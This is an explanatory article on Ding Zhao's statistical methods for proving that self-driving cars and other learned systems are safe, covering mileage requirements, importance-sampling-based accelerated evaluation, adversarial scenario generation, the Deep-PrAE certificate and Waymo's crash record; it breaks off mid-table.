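# Ding Zhao on how to show that learned systems are safe

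## Who is Ding Zhao, and why does he say that road testing cannot show a car is safe?

Ding Zhao is an associate professor of mechanical engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, where he directs the Safe AI Lab. He studies how to measure the chance that a self-driving car, or another AI-controlled machine, will fail dangerously. He is best known for a set of statistical methods for testing automated vehicles in simulation, which he and his co-authors call accelerated evaluation. The methods address a problem with road testing, which is that the crashes that matter most are so rare that engineers could run a test fleet for years without learning how often its cars get into them.

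He began working on the problem at the University of Michigan, where Huei Peng supervised his doctoral thesis, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2016). He stayed on as a research scientist, working with Mcity, the university's centre for testing connected and automated vehicles, and moved to Carnegie Mellon in 2018, according to the Innovators Under 35 profile *Ding Zhao* (2021). The US National Science Foundation funded him through a CAREER award from June 2021 to May 2026. In the project abstract, Zhao proposes methods for evaluating deep learning systems, reinforcement learning systems (which learn by trial and reward) and larger machines built from several modules.

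The lab's stated mission has changed. In his lecture slides *Test Autonomous Vehicles on the Publics Streets*, Zhao (2020) promised "verifiable, explainable, reliable, affordable, and good-for-all AI". The CMU Safe AI Lab now gives its mission as "Build Trustworthy AI Generalist for Critical Applications at Scale" and lists healthcare alongside transport. A generalist is a system that copes with environments it has not seen before. Zhao's abstract for a January 2024 lecture, posted by Bay Area Science (2024), still opens with rare events and their connection to safety evaluation.

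Four terms recur in this work. A learned system is one whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. For an outside tester, it is usually also a black-box system, meaning that the tester can run it and watch what it does but does not know, or cannot analyse, its inner logic. A rare event is an outcome, such as a crash, so improbable that ordinary testing hardly ever produces it. A scenario is a described traffic situation, with its road users and their possible behaviour, in which a tester tests the system. One example is a car cutting in from the next lane, at some range of speeds and gaps.

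### How many miles it takes

Zhao and Peng (2017) make the fullest case against road testing in *From the Lab to the Street*, a white paper for Mcity. They argue that even the largest test programmes of the day fell far short of showing that a car is safe. In Mcity's *New way to test self-driving cars could cut 99.9% of validation costs* (2017), Zhao compares testing an ordinary car to taking a patient's blood pressure, and says testing an automated one is "more like giving someone an IQ test". A crash test measures what happens to the occupants in one collision at a known speed, whereas a test of an automated car has to measure how well it avoids collisions in traffic that never repeats exactly.

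To say that a self-driving car is safer than a person, a tester needs to know how often people crash. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021), which has Zhao as last author, puts the human rate at about 1.5 accidents per 100 million miles but doesn't specify the kind of accident. That figure only makes sense for fatal crashes, and it is a little high even for those. Zhao and Peng cite federal statistics of one police-reported crash per 530,000 miles, or nearly 190 per 100 million, and one fatal crash per 100 million. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives about 210 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, and a fatal rate of between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million since 2014. The distinction matters because the number of miles a tester needs depends almost entirely on which crashes are counted.

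Suppose crashes happen independently at a rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is then e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, a tester needs a crash-free run so long that a car with rate r would complete it only 5% of the time. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, rn must be about 3, so the tester needs about 3/r miles. If r is 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, that is 200 million miles without a fatal crash.

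Even this is optimistic, because one fatal crash along the way, whoever was to blame, raises the requirement to about 316 million miles. A car exactly twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail the test, since it has only about a 22% chance of driving 200 million miles without a fatal crash. Proving a modest improvement takes far more miles. Zhao's slides attribute a figure of 11 billion miles to a 2016 report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, and the white paper repeats it as the distance needed to show, with 80% confidence, that a car is 90% safer than human drivers. That description appears to be a mistake, because showing this would take roughly 1.6 billion miles without a fatal crash. Eleven billion is about right for detecting a 20% improvement with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success. The conclusion about road testing still holds, but the white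 paper overstates how hard it is to prove a large improvement.

Software updates also complicate road testing. A crash rate applies only to the system that drove the miles, and a retrained network is, strictly speaking, a different system. If testers could inspect the network and confirm that an update changed nothing relevant to braking, for example, they might still count the old miles. They have no sound basis for doing so with a black box, and may have to start the count again.

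### His objections to the usual tests

In 2017, cost was reason enough to object to road testing, the obvious method. Zhao and Peng estimate that a test driver in city traffic covers at most 200 miles in an eight-hour shift. At that pace, one car running round the clock would take about nine years to reach 2 million miles, a hundredth of the 200 million. They put the price of a field trial that yields statistically meaningful results at $10 million or more, and expect a useful incident only about once every 100,000 miles, so most of the money pays for uneventful driving. Zhao also discussed with Michele Kyrouz whether safety would take billions of road miles, on the *Ding Zhao* (2018) episode of her podcast, Smarter Cars.

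Regulators and consumer bodies have a cheaper method, the test matrix, a fixed list of scenarios that every car goes through. Euro NCAP, the European programme that awards cars safety stars, works this way. A test of automatic emergency braking, for example, might include a stopped car ahead, a car ahead at steady speed, and a car ahead that brakes. Arief and colleagues object that such lists are drawn from crash databases and so reflect only how human drivers have crashed. People crash because they are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A learned system does none of these things, but it may misread an odd reflection or a gesture that no human driver would find difficult, and the database will not include that failure. A manufacturer can also tune a car to any list known in advance.

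The remaining option is to test the car in deliberately difficult scenarios, which engineers can pick by judgement or find with a search algorithm that looks for crashes. Zhao and Peng think this is a good way for a company to find faults in its own design, but it gives no failure rate. If a search finds forty crashes, engineers know that those crashes are possible, but not whether they would happen once a week or once a century. The method also doesn't allow a fair comparison between cars, since the worst case for one design may be harmless to another. For these reasons, Zhao and Peng rule it out for government standards and for setting insurance premiums.

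Each of these objections is sound, but the last two matter only to someone who wants a numerical estimate of risk. A regulator content with a minimum standard ("brakes for a stopped car at 30 mph") can use a test matrix. Zhao argues that people need the estimate for a learned system on public roads. He and his co-authors also doubt that formal verification can handle a black box, which leaves simulation, with importance sampling to make the rare crashes common enough to count.

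### What the driverless fleets have shown since

When Zhao and Peng wrote, no company was carrying the public without a driver at any scale. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and Waymo says they now drive millions of miles a week. Cost is now a much weaker objection to road testing, because there is no test driver to pay and passengers cover part of the cost.

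Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, weighting the human figures towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The table shows those rates alongside the calculation above. The first three human rates are Waymo's benchmarks, and the last is the one Arief and colleagues use.

| Kind of crash | Human rate per million miles | Crash-free miles needed for 95% confidence | Waymo's rate per million miles |
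|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 0.67 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 0.29 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 0.01 |
| Death | 0.015 | 200 million | not published separately |

Waymo's cars did have crashes, so they needed more miles than the third column shows, but for the first three rows they have driven many times more than enough. Waymo counts 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, or about 3 instead of an expected 58. The record is also long enough to break down by crash type. There were 15 injury crashes at intersections against an expected 404, and 7 with pedestrians against an expected 93. Rear-end collisions improved least, at 88 against an expected 169. Some categories still have too few crashes to support a conclusion.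 For example, there were 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag against an expected 13, a difference that is not statistically significant.

These are a company's figures about its own product, so outside evidence is useful. Waymo must report its crashes to the federal road safety agency, and its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them. One covered 7.1 million miles and found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes and a 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes. The other covered 56.7 million miles, enough to split the crashes into eleven types, and the rate again fell most at intersections.

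The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Robotaxi companies report minor scrapes that human drivers would not, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the account of each incident from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met that test. Counting only those crashes, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that they had 81% fewer injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

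The results vary a lot by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The reduction in San Francisco may be smaller partly because IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including quiet suburbs, while Waymo's cars drove on the denser and more dangerous streets. Teoh and colleagues admit that judging what a reasonable person would report is subjective. Still, two groups with different methods and interests agree that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, and they agree on the size of the reduction for injuries.

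For injury crashes on city streets, road driving has shown what Zhao and Peng thought it could not practically show. It has not yet done so for deaths. Waymo has passed 200 million miles, but the calculation requires that none of them included a fatal crash. Waymo's count of serious crashes combines deaths with severe injuries, and a single death among those roughly three cases would leave the question open at 271 million miles. A proper test would also need a local human rate, since 1.5 per 100 million is a national average that includes freeways. It would have to count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human total. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to judge fatalities. In the meantime it points to a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced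 the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from selected scenarios and so has the limitation Zhao describes, that it gives no rate.

His point about software changes holds up better than his point about cost. Waymo pools the miles of all its releases because, it says, splitting them would weaken the statistics. The pooled record therefore covers many versions of the software, most of which are no longer in use. In principle, the company could now judge a new release separately for injury crashes, since a couple of million miles would usually be enough at its present crash rate, and the fleet covers that distance within days. But the evidence would arrive after the release was already driving among pedestrians. Waymo uses a separate internal process to decide whether software is fit to deploy, and treats the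 road record as a later check on that process. For fatal crashes, no release is likely to stay in service long enough to be judged separately.

The record is limited in other ways too. Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to compare, and the cities in its data get almost no snow. Other operators, including Zoox and the now-closed Cruise, have had to report crashes but not mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

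## How does he test for crashes that almost never happen?

In accelerated evaluation, the tester simulates drivers who behave more dangerously than real ones, then calculates what the resulting crashes imply for ordinary roads. Zhao and Peng compare this to the way carmakers test for rust, which is to expose a car to concentrated salt and damp air, then use known corrosion rates to work out how many years of weather that exposure represents.

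Researchers first fit a probability model to recordings of human driving. They then shift the model so that dangerous behaviour becomes common, and run the automated car in simulation against the shifted traffic. Finally, they weight each crash by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that situation under the original model divided by its probability under the shifted one. If the shift made a situation a thousand times more common, a crash in it counts as a thousandth of a crash. In his 2020 slides, Zhao calls the shift "skew" and the correction "skew back". The general technique is called importance sampling, and engineers and insurers used it for rare events long before anyone applied it to cars.

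### A worked example

In a simple example, a random quantity X has a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and a "crash" is any value of 4 or more. The probability p of a crash is 3.17 in 100,000. Naive Monte Carlo estimates p by drawing values at random and counting the crashes. After n runs, the estimate's standard error as a share of p is √((1−p)/(np)). Reducing it to 10% takes 100(1−p)/p runs, or about 3.2 million, and only about 100 of them will be crashes.

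The tester can instead draw from a normal distribution centred on 4, so that half the draws are crashes. Each crash at a value x is then weighted by the likelihood ratio e^(8−4x), which is about 0.00034 at x = 4 and 0.000006 at x = 5. The tester adds up these weights and divides by the total number of draws, including those that aren't crashes. On average this gives exactly p. A 10% standard error now needs 100(M/p² − 1) runs, where M is the average squared weight over all draws, with non-crashes counting as zero. Here M/p² is about 5.5, so about 450 runs are enough.

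Shifting the distribution too far increases the number of runs needed, so a tester can't simply make the simulated traffic as dangerous as possible. With the distribution centred on 8, nearly every draw is a crash, but the same precision takes about 1.1 million runs. Almost all the probability of a real crash lies just above 4, where this distribution seldom draws. The estimate therefore depends on a few draws with very large weights, and a test with too few runs will usually miss them and give an estimate that is too low.

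The ideal shifted distribution is the original one restricted to crashes. Every run would then crash with a weight of exactly p, the crash probability, so one run would be enough to find p. But building this distribution requires already knowing p. Zhao and his co-authors approximate the distribution with the cross-entropy method, which simulates a batch of situations, refits the shifted curves to the weighted crashes, and repeats.

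### The lane-change study

In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) applied this to a human driver cutting in front of an automated car. Their data came from Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a project that recorded everyday driving in 2,842 vehicles in and around Ann Arbor, Michigan. Of these, 98 sedans carried cameras that could measure the distance to a car entering their lane. These sedans recorded 403,581 lane changes, and the team kept the 173,692 in which the gap was closing.

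The model describes each cut-in with three numbers: the speed of the car changing lanes, the gap behind it, and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. The team drew speeds directly from the recordings. They modelled the reciprocals of the other two, so that small gaps and short times fall in the tails of the distributions. They fitted a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution to the reciprocal of the gap, and an exponential distribution, whose mean falls as speed rises, to the reciprocal of the time to collision. The two had little correlation at a given speed, so the model treats them as independent.

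The car under test was a computer model based on a 2011 Volvo V60, with adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking. The team warns that the model may not represent the production system well. The model follows hand-written rules, and the study didn't test a learned system. Importance sampling would work the same way on one, because it needs only the outcome of each run.

The team estimated the rates of conflicts, crashes and injuries. A conflict occurs when the automated car enters a zone around the other car, reaching from 4 feet ahead of its bumper to 30 feet behind it. A crash occurs when the gap falls to zero. For injuries, they used a published formula that converts impact speed into the chance of a moderate to fatal injury. They stopped when the 80% confidence interval was within 20% of the estimate on either side.

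| Outcome | Miles of ordinary driving needed | Miles needed with shifted traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Moderate to fatal injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

Importance sampling accounts for only part of these speed-ups. For conflicts, it cut the number of simulated cut-ins from about 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The other factor of 170 or so comes from simulating only the few seconds around each cut-in, whereas a real driver covers 7.6 miles between closing cut-ins. Naive Monte Carlo could skip those miles too. The speed-up of 300 to 100,000 times that Zhao and Peng claim for accelerated evaluation as a whole also includes the saving from leaving out uneventful driving. Importance sampling does contribute more for rarer events, which are the ones testers need it for.

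The search also showed which situations are difficult for this particular car. To produce conflicts, it shortened the gaps and barely changed the time to collision. To produce crashes, it shortened the time to collision instead and barely changed the gaps, because the emergency brake reacts to time to collision.

Most driving data comes from ordinary driving, so a single curve fitted to all of it may fit badly in the tail, where the crashes are. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017) therefore split the range into pieces and fitted a separate curve to each. Shifting each piece separately also made the sampling more efficient. Estimating the crash rate took 7,840 runs on average, compared with 12,320 for a single shifted curve and about 55 million for naive Monte Carlo. However, finding a good shift took another 24,000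 runs for the piecewise method and 30,000 for the single curve. Counting those runs, the piecewise method is about 1,700 times faster than naive Monte Carlo, rather than the reported 7,000 times.

### Finding scenarios to test

Cut-ins are one of very many driving situations, and a low crash rate in cut-ins is no evidence about left turns. Zhao's group has also modelled left turns and pedestrian crossings, but somebody still has to decide which scenarios to include. This is the problem of coverage, or how much of the range of possible situations the tests account for. In his slides, Zhao objects to researchers choosing scenarios by judgement. He proposes instead to extract "traffic primitives" with an algorithm that divides recordings into recurring building blocks without human labels.

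Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation*, with Zhao as last author, cover methods that create dangerous scenarios artificially. They define a scenario by its fixed surroundings, the starting state of the road users, and how those road users then behave. They sort the methods by the information each one uses:

- Data-driven methods use recordings alone. They replay them, alter them at random, or train a model to produce similar traffic. Plain replay rarely contains anything dangerous.
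- Adversarial methods run the car under test and use its reactions to find scenarios that it handles badly.
- Knowledge-based methods add experts' rules or other outside knowledge, for example to rule out physically impossible traffic.

The survey names five unsolved problems: fidelity, efficiency, diversity, transferability and controllability. Fidelity and diversity matter most for coverage. Most methods can produce realistic scenarios or dangerous ones, but not both at once. A method that only maximises danger can succeed by finding one deadly situation and repeating it.

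In *Learning to Collide*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2020) built an adversarial generator that places a cyclist at a junction. Given the car's route and target speed, a neural network sets, in order, the cyclist's position (two coordinates), the direction of travel, and how close the car must be before the cyclist starts moving. They trained the network with reinforcement learning. The reward rises as the cyclist gets closer to the car, with a bonus of 10 for a collision and a penalty of 20 for placing the cyclist almost on the car's path, since no driver could be expected to cope with that. The training also rewards variety.

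The team trained the generator on 10 routes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, at target speeds between 20 and 50 km/h, and tested it on 4 other routes. The generator produced dangerous scenarios more efficiently than designing them by hand or using a grid search, which tries combinations of settings systematically. It also adjusted its choices to new routes and speeds. But the car was driven by a simple controller that follows a set path, so the result is weak evidence of how easily the generator could make a commercial system fail. The team also says it hasn't solved the problem for scenes with hundreds of road users.

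Like any search for crashes, such a generator doesn't give a crash rate. Importance sampling alone can't calculate one from its collisions, because each weight depends on both the probability that the generator chose a given position and direction for the cyclist and the probability that a real cyclist would be there, moving that way. The generator can supply only the first, since it never learned from real cyclists. It must also have some chance of producing every scenario that would cause a crash, because weighting can't make up for a kind of scenario it never produces.

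Zhao and his co-authors combined the two approaches in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021). A learned adversary controls the surroundings at every time step, and each step gets its own weight. This suits traffic, where danger often comes from a series of moves and not just the starting positions. In a small grid world where a moving patch of lava could block or destroy the agent, the method estimated a failure rate of about 4 in 1,000 from 552 episodes, while naive Monte Carlo took 19,306. Car crashes are far rarer than that. The method also assumes that the tester knows how the real surroundings behave and can alter them in the simulator.

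The group's later work moved towards controlling what a generator produces. A project poster by Ding and Zhao (2024), *CAREER*, features RealGen, which retrieves existing traffic examples to guide how it generates new ones. More recent papers that cite the survey continue in this direction. *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025) introduces a dataset balanced across collision types, which directly addresses diversity. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses large language models to draft formal descriptions of the scenarios to generate. *KG-ASG* (2026) treats guidance by such large general-purpose models as a separate family of methods. Language models may well produce situations that no recording contains, but they don't provide the missing probability either.

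### Errors in the traffic model

The main objection to accelerated evaluation is that its estimates are only as accurate as the traffic model and the simulator. Importance sampling gives the same estimate as naive Monte Carlo on the same model with fewer runs, so any error in the model carries over to the result.

In the lane-change work, the crash estimate depends on extending the fitted curves beyond nearly all of the data. Under the study's stopping rule, naive Monte Carlo needs about 41/p runs, where p is the probability that a cut-in causes a crash. The 47.1 million miles in the table correspond to about 6.2 million cut-ins, so p is about 6.7 per million. Huang and colleagues, using the same recordings, estimate 0.74 per million. Differences in the simulated car may explain part of this ninefold gap. At either rate, the expected number of crash-causing cut-ins among the 173,692 recorded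 is about one or none.

The choice of curve then becomes critical. Zhao, Lam and colleagues found that a Pareto and an exponential distribution fitted the time-to-collision data almost equally well, and chose the exponential for simplicity. If a Pareto curve has the same mean as an exponential curve and a shape parameter of 0.1, which is a fairly light tail for a Pareto, their probabilities of exceeding the mean differ by about 5%, but their probabilities of exceeding twelve times the mean differ by a factor of 34. It would be hard to tell these two curves apart using ordinary driving data, and the 20% margin in the study doesn't include the uncertainty about which curve is right.

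Henry Liu and Shuo Feng of the University of Michigan describe the general problem in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022). They use the term "curse of rarity" to mean that dangerous events are so rare that most data contain almost no information about them. A safer car produces even less of this information. They point out that an error of 1 in 10,000 in the probability of some driving behaviour would be harmless for most purposes, but is unacceptable when the events of interest have a probability of 1 in a million.

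The curse affects learned scenario generators too. Liu and Feng prove that, under certain assumptions, if dangerous events make up a fraction ρ of the data, a training step that uses all the data has at least 1/ρ times as much noise (measured as variance) as one that uses only the dangerous events. If one event in a million is dangerous, that factor is a million. They propose training only on the dangerous events, which requires a way to recognise them.

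They also argue that importance sampling works badly in complicated scenes, because the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Suppose a tester shifts 100 independent normal variables by half a standard deviation each, and none of them affects whether the car crashes. The average squared weight goes up by a factor of e^25, or about 70 billion, and the number of runs needed goes up by roughly the same factor. The lane-change model had only three variables, but a busy junction may need hundreds. Liu and Feng's *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, in the version published in 2024, repeats the criticism and adds that many methods can therefore handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

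A better-fitting curve would not solve the problem of edge cases, which Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, describes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. He defines an edge case as anything under-represented in a system's training data, including new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a car should stop and then start normally at a fixed stop sign that a pedestrian is resting a hand on, but if a road worker is holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it round. Koopman expects a huge number of such cases, each very unlikely but together too common to ignore, and thinks that companies will not be able to collect them all. Some crashes will therefore involve things for which the traffic model used in accelerated evaluation has no variable, such as a road worker with a sign, and shifting gaps and speeds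 will not produce them.

Koopman also describes today's robotaxis as hybrids, because they call on remote human assistants when the software is uncertain. A simulation of the software alone would leave out both the assistants' help and their mistakes.

Zhao and his co-authors accept much of this. Ding, Xu and colleagues separate modelling uncertainty from sampling uncertainty, and say that more runs reduce only sampling uncertainty. They advise testers to balance their effort between the two. Zhao and Peng wrote in 2017 that they had far too little data on the situations a highly automated car must handle. They listed what their scenarios still lacked, including snow and fog on the sensors, gestures from other drivers, jaywalkers, and cars running red lights.

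Their replies address parts of the objection. Piecewise curves fit the tail better where there is data. Traffic primitives make the choice of scenarios less arbitrary, although an algorithm can only extract what the recordings contain. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) combines importance sampling with deep learning to handle many variables. Zhao, Lam and colleagues also suggest repeating the critical cut-ins from their simulations on a test track with a real car, which would remove errors in the simulated vehicle but not those in the traffic model.

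The traffic model needs more recordings of dangerous driving, and these are now much easier to get than in 2016. The lane-change model drew on 1.3 million miles of driving. Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 200 times as much by June 2026. If cars cut in front of them as often as they did in Michigan, which is uncertain, their sensors would have recorded between 26 and 240 cut-ins severe enough to make the simulated Volvo crash. If Waymo shared the data, that would be enough to check the tail of the curve directly, at least for this scenario.

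## When does an estimated failure rate count as a certificate?

An importance sampling estimate can be far too low and still look precise. This happens when a system can fail in more than one way and the shifted distribution makes only one of them common. In their conference paper on Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE), Arief and colleagues prove that the usual check on precision does not reveal this error, and they propose a method that avoids it under certain assumptions.

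In the previous section's worked example, the car crashed whenever X, a standard normal quantity, was 4 or more. Suppose it also crashes whenever X is −3.6 or less. The true crash probability rises from 3.17 to 19.1 in 100,000. A tester who doesn't know about the new crashes draws 10,000 values from the bell curve centred on 4, as before. The chance that even one of them falls at −3.6 or below is about one in seven billion, so the estimate comes out near 3.17 in 100,000, a sixth of the true value. The tester also calculates a standard error of about 2%, because the calculation uses only the values drawn.

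Importance sampling is still correct on average here, but only because extremely rare, huge overestimates balance out the low estimates. A draw at −3.6 would have a weight of about 5 billion. One experiment in seven billion would include such a draw, and its estimated probability would be more than 500,000. The true relative error (the variance of one run divided by the square of the probability) is about 1.6 × 10^14, while the estimate from the sample is 4.5. Reaching a 10% standard error this way would take about 30 billion times as many runs as naive Monte Carlo.

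The theorem covers any case with crashes at γ or above and at −kγ or below, for k between 0 and 3. As γ grows, the true relative error grows exponentially, but with any feasible number of runs the estimate settles on the probability of the upper tail alone. The conference paper shows only that the relative error the tester observes is at most of order n² after n runs, which is a weak result because that error can never exceed n. A longer version by Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, fixes this by showing that the observed error very probably grows only in proportion to γ.

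The remedy is to sample around every dominating point. A dominating point is the most likely way for the failure to happen within one region of the inputs. In the example, drawing half the values around each of the two dominating points, 4 and −3.6, gives the right answer, with a standard error of 2.5% after 10,000 runs. The faulty test's reported standard error was 2%, so a tester who chose the test with the better reported precision would pick the faulty one.

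With a black box, nobody knows in advance where the dominating points are. The cross-entropy method can converge on one and miss the rest. Adaptive multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event through a sequence of less rare ones, has not been proven to avoid the same error.

### How Deep-PrAE works

Deep-PrAE replaces the black box with a neural network that may classify a safe input as dangerous but never classifies a dangerous input as safe. The tester then analyses the network, whose inner workings are known.

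1. Run the simulated car on several thousand inputs and label each one as a crash or safe. Any method can choose these first-stage inputs, including a flawed one, but inputs near the boundary between crashing and not crashing are the most useful.
2. Train a neural network on the labels to score how dangerous any input is.
3. Move the threshold above which a score counts as dangerous, until every input that the network calls safe is one that the first-stage results prove safe.
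4. Find every dominating point of the network's danger region. The network uses simple units that are either on or off, so mixed-integer programming, which optimises over a mixture of continuous and yes/no variables, can search it exactly. The solver finds the most likely dangerous input, cuts away the part of the region beyond it, and repeats until nothing is left.
5. Sample from an equal mixture of bell curves centred on those points, and add up the weights of the draws that the network calls dangerous.

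The third step assumes that making a dangerous input more extreme in any coordinate leaves it dangerous, a property called orthogonal monotonicity. It follows that making a safe input milder leaves it safe. For example, suppose the coordinates are how hard the car ahead brakes and how slippery the road is. If the simulated car copes with a certain braking force on a wet road, it must also cope with gentler braking on a drier one. Each safe result therefore proves a whole box of inputs safe, from the mildest possible input up to the one tested.

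The tester counts everything outside these boxes as dangerous, tested or not. All the real crashes must lie in that remainder, so its probability is an upper bound on the crash probability. The network's danger region covers the whole remainder and perhaps a little more, so its probability is also an upper bound. The final step only estimates the probability of the network's region, so it doesn't run the car.

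Arief and colleagues call the resulting guarantee a relaxed efficiency certificate. The chance that the estimate falls below (1 − ε)p must be at most δ, where p is the true probability and ε and δ are chosen tolerances. The number of runs needed must also grow no faster than some power of log(1/p). If p falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million, naive Monte Carlo needs 10,000 times as many runs, while log(1/p) only doubles.

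The certificate is "relaxed" because it limits only underestimates. A method that always answered "probability 1" would satisfy it, so the bound is useful only if it is close to the true probability. The paper proves a limit on how far the bound can exceed that probability, but one term in the limit shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the d-th root of the number of first-stage samples, where d is the number of inputs. With 15 inputs, halving that term takes about 33,000 times as many samples. Testers can still measure the gap, because the same procedure in reverse gives a lower bound, using the fact that if one case crashes, every more extreme case does too.

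### The two experiments

The conference paper's first experiment has only two inputs and a failure region with two dominating points. The team knew the region's exact shape, so they could calculate the true failure rate separately. At one setting it was 4.1 × 10^−24, far below any rate that matters for road safety.

Cross-entropy with a single bell curve found only one of the dominating points. Its estimates were about 50% too low, even though its reported error was under 5% at almost every setting. Multilevel splitting came out 30% to 40% too low. Deep-PrAE started from the same flawed cross-entropy samples and still gave an upper bound above the true value every time. Cross-entropy with two bell curves also worked well, but someone testing a black box would not know that it needed two.

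The team also tried a simpler variant that skips the neural network and works directly with the boxes. Its bounds held but were up to 100 times looser than Deep-PrAE's. The corners of the boxes' jagged outline produced 64 dominating points, whereas the real region has two.

In the second experiment, an automated car follows a human-driven one for 60 seconds. The lead car changes its acceleration at random every four seconds, which gives 15 random inputs. With the weakest brakes, the simpler variant needed 5,644 dominating points, while Deep-PrAE needed 42 and found them in about a quarter of the time. Naive simulation produced no crashes in 10,000 runs.

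The experiment cannot confirm that the bounds hold, because the true crash probability in this case is unknown. The team infers that single-curve cross-entropy and multilevel splitting underestimated it, because two other methods, which may also underestimate it, gave higher figures.

The team says Deep-PrAE needs 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds to judge whether the crash rate is below 1 in 100 million, compared with 3.7 months for naive simulation. The two times probably aren't for the same precision. Deep-PrAE's figure is for an error of about 1%. Naive simulation would need about a trillion runs to estimate so small a probability that closely, which would mean 100,000 runs a second to finish in 3.7 months. The 1% is also the sampling error around the upper bound, and doesn't measure how far the bound is from the crash rate.

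### What the certificate leaves open

The certificate applies to the estimator and doesn't show that the car is safe. A car that crashes often could still have a certified crash rate, and a regulator would still have to decide what rate is acceptable.

Any error in the traffic model also affects the certificate, as it does every estimate from accelerated evaluation. In their longer paper, Arief and colleagues say that "black box" refers only to the system's logic, and that the tester must know the probability distribution of the inputs and be able to change it.

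The conference paper requires inputs that follow a bell curve. The longer paper extends the method to most light-tailed distributions, in which extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast. That still excludes the Pareto distribution that Zhao and his co-authors fitted to gaps in the lane-change study. Testers could avoid this limit by converting each input to a bell-curve scale. If the inputs are independent, the conversion preserves monotonicity, because it never changes which of two values is more extreme.

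Monotonicity is a much bigger assumption for a learned system than for the car in the second experiment. That car was driven by the Intelligent Driver Model, a hand-written formula that sets acceleration from the car's speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference in their speeds. Even so, Arief and colleagues call this case only close to orthogonally monotone. Their evidence is a set of plots that vary two of the first five inputs at a time, which covers 10 of the 105 possible pairs among all 15 inputs. Exceptions are plausible because if the lead car brakes hard early on, the following car slows down too, and later braking may then be less dangerous.

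A neural network can fail in a small pocket of inputs surrounded by safe ones. Suppose a car crashes when X is 4 or more, and also when X is between 2 and 2.1. If a first-stage run at 3.9 is safe, the method marks everything from 0 to 3.9 as safe, including the pocket. The supposed upper bound is then about 5 in 100,000, although the true probability is about 490 in 100,000. With one input variable, a few hundred samples would probably hit the pocket and expose the mistake. With hundreds of variables, they could easily miss it, and the tester would again have a precise-looking figure that is far too low. The team says the guarantee does not hold for such systems, and suggests training a mapping that would convert their inputs into a monotone form.

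### Later versions by the same group

The longer 2021 paper adds two tests that do satisfy the monotonicity assumption. In one, failure means landing outside a five-dimensional ball, so every point on the ball's surface is a dominating point and no finite mixture can include them all. The cross-entropy estimate was too low even with 75 bell curves, and its reported error was again small. Deep-PrAE gave valid upper bounds using 49 to 153 dominating points, depending on network size. In the other test, a ten-step random walk, the bound was at most 2.5 times the true probability.

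In *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, Arief and colleagues give up the guarantee to get a closer estimate. They argue that an upper bound is of little use for comparing two cars with similar crash rates. Their new method, Deep IS, leaves the network's threshold unchanged and uses the network only to decide where to sample, then runs the real system on each sample. They also tighten the Deep-PrAE bound by collecting the first-stage samples in batches, each concentrated around the dominating points found so far.

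They tested all the versions on two problems. In the first, one car cuts in front of the automated car while another follows close behind. In the second, a neural network classifies images of German traffic signs with random noise added to every pixel.

| Method | Driving: runs for 20% error | Driving: estimate ÷ reference value | Signs: runs for 10% error | Signs: estimate ÷ reference value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
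| Naive Monte Carlo | 431,210 | 1 | 18.2 million | 1 |
| Deep IS | 178,832 | 1.01 | 418,983 | 1.02 |
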